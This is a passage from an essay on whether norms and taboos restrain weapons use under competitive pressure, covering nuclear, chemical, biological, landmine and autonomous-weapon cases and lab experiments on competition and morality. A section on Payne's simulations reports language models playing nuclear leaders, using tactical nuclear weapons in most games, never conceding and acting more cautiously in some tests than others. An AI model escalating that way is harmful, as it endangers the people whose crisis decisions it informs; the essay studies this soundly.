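On 11 February Eisenhower suggested using tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons on the Kaesong area. Both sides had agreed not to attack it during armistice talks, and enemy troops had since filled it. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles raised "the moral problem". Dulles thought the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others and wanted to "break down this false distinction". Eisenhower said that if the allies objected, the United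 States might ask them to send three or more divisions instead.

Some of his generals doubted that the bomb would be effective. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion at a Department of State* describes a meeting in about late March at which General Collins pointed out that the enemy had dug in along a 150-mile front. Tests the week before had shown that men in good trenches could survive close to an explosion. American forces depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon, which would make excellent targets if the Soviet Union responded with its own nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze of the State Department said that no firm policy ruled out the bomb and that officials had to weigh its advantages and disadvantages. One disadvantage was that an ineffective attack would make the whole American stockpile less frightening.

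On 31 March a civilian adviser proposed using "a couple of atomic weapons" in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the allies would react very badly because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower and Dulles agreed completely that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted that the United States could not use the bomb while world opinion remained as it was.

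The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on 13 May Eisenhower suggested atomic weapons might be cheaper than shipping ordinary shells to Korea and firing them at dugouts. The acting secretary of state, Walter Bedell Smith, warned that bombing targets outside Korea could make NATO fall apart for a time, but added that "much would be forgiven us if we were quickly successful".

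A week later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, recommended that any larger effort extend the war beyond Korea and include atomic bombs. The council adopted their plan as "a general guide" in case it needed one. Eisenhower's "only real worry", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), was Soviet intervention, and he especially feared air raids on Japanese cities. China accepted terms a few weeks later, and an armistice ended the fighting in July 1953.

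These minutes are strong evidence that a taboo existed. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to get rid of it, and they had no reason to invent it in a secret meeting. The minutes are weaker evidence that the taboo prevented an attack. Tannenwald argues that the two men worried far more about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. This fits what Dulles said in February and March, but in May Eisenhower named Soviet intervention as his main concern. The allies also objected partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would bomb them.

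Eisenhower never had to decide whether to forgo nuclear weapons, because China settled first. Goddard and Larkin nonetheless summarise Tannenwald as arguing that his decision to forgo them was "deeply normative". Tannenwald's own claim is more modest, that the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and gained time for other things to happen. No one knows whether the taboo would have held through another year of stalemate, but it outlasted Eisenhower's attempt to weaken it. After a conference with the British and French in Bermuda that December, Dulles reported "very stubborn resistance" to treating atomic weapons as normal, according to the Office of the Historian.

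In Vietnam the United States had plenty of warheads and suitable targets, including ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, recalled very little fear that Russia or China would reply with nuclear weapons. But officials did fear a wider war with China, so the taboo was not their only reason for restraint. By 1991 some officials seemed to regard nuclear attack as hardly an option. One reportedly said of using the bomb against Iraq, "We just don't do things like that" (Price and Tannenwald, *Norms and Deterrence*). The remark is good evidence of a taboo in the strict sense, but American conventional weapons were enough to defeat Iraq, so the United States gave up little by not using nuclear ones.

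Price and Tannenwald reply that the United States developed those weapons partly because its leaders felt unable to use nuclear ones. The norm may also have contributed to earlier practical obstacles. General James Gavin, who promoted tactical nuclear weapons, complained that the army was unready to use them in Korea partly because of moral qualms. The lack of preparation for challenge trials may likewise have been partly the effect of a norm. It is therefore impossible to say exactly how much of the restraint each explanation accounts for.

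A norm can also weaken when technology removes the reason for it. Goddard and Larkin consider small, accurate nuclear weapons that might destroy a bunker while killing few civilians. Someone who rejects all nuclear weapons on principle would still object to them, but someone who objects only to mass killing might not.

### Chemical weapons

The norm against chemical weapons began at a conference in The Hague in 1899, where governments banned shells that spread suffocating gas before anyone had made one. Richard Price writes in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead of shells, and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men to pieces.

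After the First World War, American and British chemical companies exaggerated the danger of gas to win import tariffs, and army gas departments did the same to keep their funding. The fear they caused increased demand for a ban. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state pushed through a complete ban on using gas in war, although a committee of experts had recommended treating it like any other weapon. The treaty never came into force, but governments reused its ban in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Each time, they could say that they were only repeating an old rule. Campaigners for a norm on AI might learn that governments accept a ban more easily when they don't seem to be giving anything up, and that such a ban can still matter later.

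In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had poison gas but did not use it against each other. Historians usually attribute this to the threat of retaliation, public and official revulsion, and armies that were unprepared for gas warfare. Fear of retaliation probably mattered most to Germany, whose leaders were murdering huge numbers of people with gas in death camps and can hardly have had a moral objection to it. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

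Price answers that fear of retaliation itself needs explaining, because both sides bombed cities with incendiaries knowing that the enemy would do the same, yet they dreaded gas more. He thinks decades of condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons, so no army could use it unnoticed. His best example is the Pacific, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. The Americans didn't use it, even though Japan posed no serious threat of gas retaliation against them. A sceptic could reply that until Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States also had to consider how gas warfare might spread to Europe.

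The violations show how limited the norm was. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Each attacker had little reason to fear retaliation in kind, as a deterrence theorist would expect. Price and Tannenwald add that governments had long applied the norm mainly to wars between countries that considered each other civilised. The Hague ban covered only wars among its members, and Italy defended itself by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilised nation. Iraq escaped serious punishment at the time because many governments were more opposed to Iran than to the use of gas.

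In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making, keeping and using the weapons. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo, because it caused an outcry and both sides in the war denied responsibility. He also said in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* that governments that hide their use of gas help mark it as abnormal.

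Later events make this look too hopeful. International investigators concluded that the Syrian government used sarin again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* notes that chemical attacks have returned in war, terrorism and assassination after some decades in which they were rare. A government that carries out a chemical attack and then denies it shows that it expects disapproval, but that expectation did not stop it from attacking.

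The norm was more effective at getting rid of stockpiles. In 2017 Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, and the United States did the same in 2023, both under international inspection. But both countries kept their nuclear weapons, so they gave up little security. Russia's use of a nerve agent in a 2018 assassination attempt in England, which it denies, also suggests that it had not declared everything.

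### Biological weapons and secrecy

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want to help develop a cheaper means of mass killing that weaker countries could copy, so giving up biological weapons suited its interests. In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but did not provide for inspectors.

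The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

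In the earlier algebra, *S* was the penalty for breaking a norm. If *q* is the chance that others will discover a breach, the penalty a government expects is only *q* × *S*. A government that sees a 10% chance of exposure will treat the penalty as a tenth as large, and may secretly take a risk that it would refuse in public. Even exposure may bring little punishment. When the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and described the programme, the British and American governments wanted good relations with Mikhail Gorbachev while the Cold War was ending. They raised the programme with him mostly in private, so most of the world had no chance to disapprove.

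Secrecy also encouraged cheating by leading countries to suspect rivals whose restraint they could not confirm. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues wrongly assumed the Americans had a hidden programme too. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991.

The norm probably had some effect. It forced the Soviet Union to disguise its work, which must have made the programme more expensive and less useful for threatening other countries. But the Soviet Union still ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, despite having publicly accepted the norm. This is the clearest case of security competition overcoming a norm, and the convention's lack of inspectors made the violation much easier.

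### Landmines and the return of a threat

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and go on killing civilians for decades after a war. In the 1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities, publicised the injuries they cause. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering, produced only limited restrictions because every participant had to agree. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa. It bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring these mines.

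The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the treaty, but the stigma spread beyond its members. The legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, and several countries that had not joined stopped making or exporting them. The United States laid almost none after 1991, and in 2014 it promised to follow most of the treaty's rules outside Korea. The treaty also made it awkward for members to fight beside American troops, because they could not help them lay mines.

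This was an achievement, but most of the armies that changed their behaviour faced no threat of invasion. American commanders could use other weapons instead, and mines are less useful to an army fighting far from home than to one defending its own border. Countries with dangerous neighbours, such as South Korea, tended to stay out of the treaty. Until 2022 nobody could tell how its members would behave if they came to fear an invasion.

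Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February tested the treaty. Russia had never joined it, and laid mines on a huge scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving, saying that the military threat to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Its government said this would give it more options for defending a border of more than 1,300 kilometres against a neighbour that used mines.

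| Country | Parliament voted to leave | Notified the UN | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

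The votes were not close, with Finland's parliament approving withdrawal by 157 to 18. Finland had given up something substantial by destroying more than a million mines after joining in 2012, but by 2025 its politicians did not treat the norm as a taboo and wanted the option back.

These countries were in the position of player A in the earlier game with a one-sided sanction. The treaty restrained them but not Russia, and as the danger of a Russian attack grew, restraint became riskier. By acting together, the first four made the sanction smaller, since no country had to face criticism alone. Ukraine, a member already at war, said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this. The United States had agreed to supply Ukraine with mines in November 2024.

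The norm retained some influence. The five governments followed the legal procedure, gave six months' notice and promised to use mines responsibly, instead of making them in secret as the Soviet Union had done with biological weapons. About 160 countries remained in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's, so staying in was a smaller sacrifice. Its foreign minister regretted Finland's decision and warned that weaker commitments would reduce the stigma and make it easier for others to use mines again.

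The withdrawals show that a norm can last a quarter century and still give way within a few years of a sharp rise in threat. The norm may still have prevented injuries before then, because mines that countries chose not to lay could not hurt anyone. This record is more encouraging for people who want to delay a dangerous AI system than for people who need permanent restraint, especially because rivalry over AI could intensify just as the systems become most dangerous.

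### The monitoring problem

A norm against a weapon would not have to rely on trust if states could check on one another. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) try to explain why states seldom arrange this. States that arm against each other spend enormous sums and often end up no safer, so both would gain by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is inspection, which must reveal enough to confirm that a state is complying but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

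Suppose two countries agree to have no more than 100 missiles each and hide them in forests. To count the missiles, inspectors have to find them, and a country that knows where its rival's missiles are can destroy them in a surprise attack. If inspectors visit only a few sites, the rival could hide another 50 elsewhere. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without endangering either country. For some weapons, no such level exists, and both countries may refuse an agreement that each would like to have.

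The argument helps explain why chemical disarmament was easier than general disarmament. An inspector who watches workers burn old gas shells learns little about how to defeat the country's army. The argument also means that a government that refuses to admit inspectors may be cheating, or may be complying but afraid of revealing a weakness. In either case, its rivals will probably assume it is cheating.

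Better monitoring technology can make the trade-off easier. Once satellites could photograph missile silos, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's without sending inspectors. AI involves a similar trade-off. To confirm that a datacentre isn't training a forbidden model, inspectors might need to examine its chips and software, and could then learn how to copy or sabotage legitimate work. A device that reported only how much computing power the datacentre used would expose less, but might miss some violations.

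### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A radio-controlled drone doesn't count if its pilot chooses the targets and decides to attack them, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all. The Harpy, for example, which Israel has sold since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars that it detects.

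The campaign to ban autonomous weapons has borrowed much from the campaign against mines. The name of the international coalition Stop Killer Robots makes the weapons sound monstrous. The coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined the coalition and Amnesty International in warning that governments should act before armies come to depend on these weapons. The chemical weapons norm supports that advice, since it started before anyone had a chemical weapon to give up. Similarly, CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

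Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that set out elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether the agreement should be legally binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Campaigners wanted them to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

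After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the conference ended without a binding treaty and gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

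More than 100 states had favoured a treaty, but a CCW decision requires consensus. Russia drew out the negotiations to obstruct stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a treaty or were willing to accept one, even though it relies heavily on drones. So even a country at war may want limits if they would also bind its enemy.

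The major powers are building autonomous weapons or the technology for them. In 2023 the American military announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, but it missed that target. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The US Air Force has flown prototypes of uncrewed jets that will fight beside piloted ones, and it says a person will decide when they fire. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean a person must approve each attack. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and armed robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has reported that Russia uses a drone that can find and choose targets by itself.

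The war in Ukraine also gives armies an immediate reason to want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. A drone that can finish an attack without a signal is much more likely to hit its target, so the army that adopts it first gains an advantage within weeks. Embryo selection was unattractive to governments because its benefits would take much longer to arrive.

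It would also be hard to tell who had broken a norm. The wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a person chose its target, whereas survivors of a gas attack have recognisable injuries and everyone would notice a nuclear explosion. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. A government could also keep a person in the process who approves whatever the computer recommends. Prompt Media cites Lavender and The Gospel, systems that Israel's army reportedly used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. People could still reject the systems' recommendations, so these are not strictly autonomous weapons, but people under time pressure may approve recommendations without really checking them.

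Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is especially severe for such weapons. A drone that needs human approval before firing and one that does not can be physically identical, and an engineer may be able to turn one into the other with a software update. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the software, which could reveal how the drone recognises its targets and therefore how to fool it. Even after a thorough inspection, the owner could change the software the next day.

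Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as Canada did with mines. They would probably have enough votes, but Russia and the United States would be free to stay out. A treaty among the remaining countries might still make some companies and engineers unwilling to build the weapons, and some AI companies already limit military uses of their models. It would not directly restrain the armies with the most advanced programmes, so its value would depend on whether stigma could influence them, as it partly influenced the United States over mines. The United States could stop laying mines because it had good alternatives, but an army whose drones stop working under jamming may have no good alternative to autonomous ones.

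## Laboratory experiments on competition

Experimenters can test how competition influences people's choices by randomly assigning some people to compete and others not to, then comparing the results. Historians cannot run a comparable test, such as repeating the Korean War without the taboo on nuclear weapons. But participants in experiments usually play for a few pounds against a stranger, so the results don't show how much pressure a company or a government could withstand.

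### A two-player AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for their race experiment, and their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Each participant represented a company racing against another participant's. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

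Unsafe also paid more straight away. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

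The table below gives the expected earnings, in units, under the rules for a race of nine rounds, the average length. The last column shows what participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
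| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe earn far less than two who always choose Safe. Yet a player whose rival always chooses Safe can raise their expected earnings from 59 to 99 by choosing Unsafe once, because a half-step lead is enough to win. As in the race models, each side gains by being slightly less careful than the other. At a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so choosing Unsafe there was hardly a failure of restraint.

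Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but there was practically no difference. They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people behaved differently than the original model predicted. Its participants chose Unsafe more often, but this may not be due to the lower risk. About 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and they played months later. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics.

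The paper's main findings come from patterns that the researchers looked for after the experiment, which makes a fluke more likely. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The researchers estimated this effect with a logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no choices. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 83% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. In the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

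The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The same estimates imply that, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

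Neither pattern proves cause and effect, and the researchers warn against reading the results as causal. For example, one player's Unsafe choice may provoke the other to choose Unsafe. If the first player then chooses Unsafe again out of habit, that choice will look like a response to the rival.

More importantly for the competition claim, every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some people might have chosen Unsafe anyway because it paid more in each round. The experiment also included no norm, so it cannot show whether one would have offset the pressure to race. Players were anonymous, nobody could punish them, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so onlookers would have had little reason to disapprove.

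### Mice and markets

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech compared people inside and outside a market. Their experiment in Bonn had 787 participants. Some chose between receiving €10 and saving a laboratory mouse that would die if they took the money. In this group, 45.9% were willing to take the money.

Other participants bargained in pairs over a mouse. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, a buyer and a seller could split €20 by agreeing on a price, with the seller receiving that price and the buyer keeping the rest. If they agreed, the mouse died. If they did not, it lived and neither got anything. About 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 76% in a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers. When people traded coupons instead of mice, the differences between markets and individual choices were small.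 Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, replied that the data could support the opposite conclusion. They argued that most shoppers see a price and decide whether to pay it, without bargaining, much like the participants who made the individual choice. Breyer and Weimann also pointed out that about the same share of mice died in the paired market (47.7%) as in the individual choice (45.9%).

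The similar death rates don't rule out an effect of the market, because a mouse in the paired market died only if two people agreed. Falk and Szech reasoned that if 45.9% of people were willing, both members of a pair would be willing only 21% of the time, so the market's death rate of 47.7% was far higher than expected. Breyer and Weimann answered that the 21% benchmark is too low, because a person who wants €15 can still trade with someone who will settle for €5. The right benchmark depends on how many such pairs there were, so the percentages alone cannot settle the disagreement.

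A simpler objection is that the two situations differed in several ways at once. Bargainers shared responsibility with another person and made the decision ten times, with only one randomly chosen round counting for payment, whereas people in the simple choice decided once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023) replicated Falk and Szech's main result, then added groups to separate the effects of these differences. They found that repeated play, not the market, had eroded people's concern for others. This suggests that AI companies, which face a similar decision with every new model, might become less cautious through repetition even without rivals.

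### The replacement excuse

People in competitive markets can tell themselves, "if I don't do it, someone else will". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly argues that other companies would soon build whatever one company refused to build. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people use this excuse for selfish choices and whether a norm stops them.

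An earlier version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise have done so, but only where people did not generally regard the selfish choice as immoral. The published version says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect.

This study is closer to the central question than the mouse experiment because it examines a norm and a form of competition together. It suggests that the excuse works best before a norm has formed, when people can still reasonably disagree about whether the act is wrong. People disagree in this way about building more powerful AI. But being replaceable is only part of competitive pressure. A trader who refuses a deal gives up a profit, while a government that refuses a weapon may also face a rival that has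 one.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

The dispute over the mice shows how much a result can depend on the design of a single experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to avoid this problem by asking many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, selected 50 at random and ran the 45 that teams delivered. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 to each, with roughly half in a competition and half in a comparison group.

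In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer. Those in the competition also received 70p if they reported a higher score than another participant, so lying could help them win. In another design, people competed for symbolic medals and decided only after the contest whether to increase or reduce other players' earnings, so reducing them could not help anyone win.

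On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with a Cohen's *d* of about −0.09. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. If individual behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

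The effect of competition varied widely between designs, even though the average was small. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would worsen behaviour in about 70% of such designs and improve it in the other 30%, and most effects would lie between −0.42 and +0.25.

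The researchers classified the designs by the type of moral behaviour, whether winners received money, and whether behaving badly could help someone win, but together these features explained only about 6% of the variation in results. The last feature matters most here because cutting safety can help a company win a race. Bad behaviour could help people win in 26 of the 45 designs. The study found no clear sign that competition did more harm in those 26, but it had too few designs to rule this out.

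One team found a possible explanation in its own experiment, in which people played a number-guessing game against an opponent and then a game that tested their honesty. Only the losers became more dishonest (*d* = −0.34), according to Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?* (2023). The team found this while exploring its data and had not replicated it. Together with the AI race experiment, this is tentative evidence that the losing side deserves the most attention.

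The small average effect is consistent with the strong competition claim, which does not require rivalry to make people less moral. In the earlier algebra, competition adds *R*, the loss an actor expects if a rival goes ahead, and a decent person may give in if *R* is large enough. The experiments offered small prizes, such as 70p or £10, so *R* was tiny. They are evidence against the idea that merely being in a competition makes most people much less moral.

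### How a minority can change a convention

Restraint depends on whether norms form and survive, as well as on competition. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues studied how a determined minority can replace an established convention. They placed 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the computer paired members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both members proposed a name for the face, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they did not. Members could not see the whole group, but each group soon settled on one name.

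The researchers then added confederates who always proposed a different name. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, but most of the others switched to the new name once confederates reached that share. Near the threshold, one or two extra confederates could therefore determine whether most of the group switched or there was no visible effect.

This is encouraging for campaigners, who may need to persuade far fewer people than a majority. But players in the game only wanted to match their partners and didn't care which name won, so they lost nothing by switching once enough partners had switched. A company that joins a pause, by contrast, gives up revenue, and if its rivals keep working despite agreeing to pause, it may gain most by working too. In the earlier model of a norm cascade, a more valuable technology had a higher tipping point, or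 none at all. Centola and colleagues also expected the threshold to vary between settings rather than always be a quarter.

The result could also work against restraint. If most AI researchers followed a norm against some kind of experiment, a committed minority who openly ignored it might persuade the others to abandon it. They would have an advantage over Centola's confederates, because the behaviour they were spreading would also benefit those who adopted it.

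### Nuclear crises between language models

Some experiments on nuclear conflict now use AI systems in place of people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models in a game announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

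At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. It lost all its games without a deadline and won 75% of the others. Since the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the results show that a model that behaves cautiously in one test may not do so in another.

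These results show how three language models behave in a game, not how people or states behave in a crisis. They are poor evidence about whether a deep norm has prevented nuclear war since 1945, though Payne argues that they challenge that view. Eisenhower had to consider deaths and the loss of allies, but a model's simulated missile causes neither. The scenarios also encouraged boldness, as some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models acted more aggressively than human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

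The simulations are more useful for judging AI systems as advisers. Payne notes that defence ministries are exploring the use of AI to help with decisions in a crisis. If officials came to rely on AI advice, a taboo that people share might have less influence on what governments did.

### An experiment on competition and sanctions together

None of these studies varied the strength of competition and of a sanction together, which would be the most direct laboratory test of the two claims. Researchers could adapt the AI race experiment by randomly assigning participants to four groups, with or without a rival and with or without a sanction.

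Players without a rival would each receive a prize of 50 units for finishing. Players with a rival would compete for a single prize of 100, so the average prize would be the same. Unsafe development would earn players more per round in every group, but an accident would destroy money set aside for a charity, which would give other people a reason to disapprove. In the two groups with a sanction, several observers would see each player's choices and could pay a small amount to reduce the earnings of anyone who chose Unsafe. A fixed deduction would be easier to control but would resemble a legal fine more than a social norm.

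The important comparison would be between the sanction's effect with a rival and its effect without one. These invented figures for the share of Unsafe choices show three possible results.

| Possible result | No rival, no sanction | No rival, sanction | Rival, no sanction | Rival, sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry overrides the sanction | 30% | 10% | 60% | 58% |
| Rivalry and the sanction act separately | 30% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
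| Rivalry strengthens the sanction | 30% | 10% | 60% | 15% |

In the top row, the sanction works only when there is little pressure, as the strong competition claim predicts. In the middle row, it reduces Unsafe choices by 20 percentage points with or without a rival, which fits the weak claim. The pattern in the bottom row could occur if players pointed out their rivals' Unsafe choices to the observers, as competing firms might expose one another.

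The experiment would need many participants, because detecting a difference in how well the sanction works takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of rivalry alone. The large differences among the 45 designs are a reason to have several teams build their own versions. Some could apply the sanction to only one of the two rivals, as when a norm has force in one country but not another. Others could hide most choices from the observers, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons.

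The experimenters should also vary the size of the prize. In the worked game, a prize ten times as large requires a sanction ten times as heavy. If people's choices followed that rule when the prize rose from £2 to £20, that would be a reason to doubt that disapproval alone could restrain companies competing for billions. If a modest sanction still worked at the larger prize, that would support the norms claim in a way the historical cases cannot.

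## Surveys and survey experiments on stigma and taboo

Researchers cannot experiment with real wars, but they can ask people what they would do in one. An ordinary poll asks everyone the same question, so it measures how many people hold an opinion. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a question that differ in one detail. If that detail is how much people would lose by showing restraint, the experiment measures how much they say they would give up to respect a norm.

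In a 2015 poll that the political scientist Scott Sagan commissioned, only 46% of Americans called the atomic bombing of Japan the right thing to do, far fewer than in 1945, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). This drop may not mean that Americans have turned against nuclear attack, because the poll did not make respondents choose between the bomb and an invasion that could kill many American soldiers. They could condemn the bombing without accepting those deaths.

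Neither surveys nor survey experiments show how people behave under pressure, because respondents face no consequences for their answers. Sagan and his co-author Benjamin Valentino argued that a survey understates support for nuclear attack because it cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. But a survey could also overstate support, because a real president would hear from frightened allies, as Eisenhower did, and would be responsible for the deaths.

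### The price of nuclear restraint

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to measure how strongly Americans objected to using nuclear weapons. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the polling firm YouGov recruited five groups of about 150 people. In one experiment, participants read a news story about terrorists in Syria who had obtained stolen Russian nuclear weapons. In the story, the United States could attack their base with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied how likely the conventional attack was to succeed.

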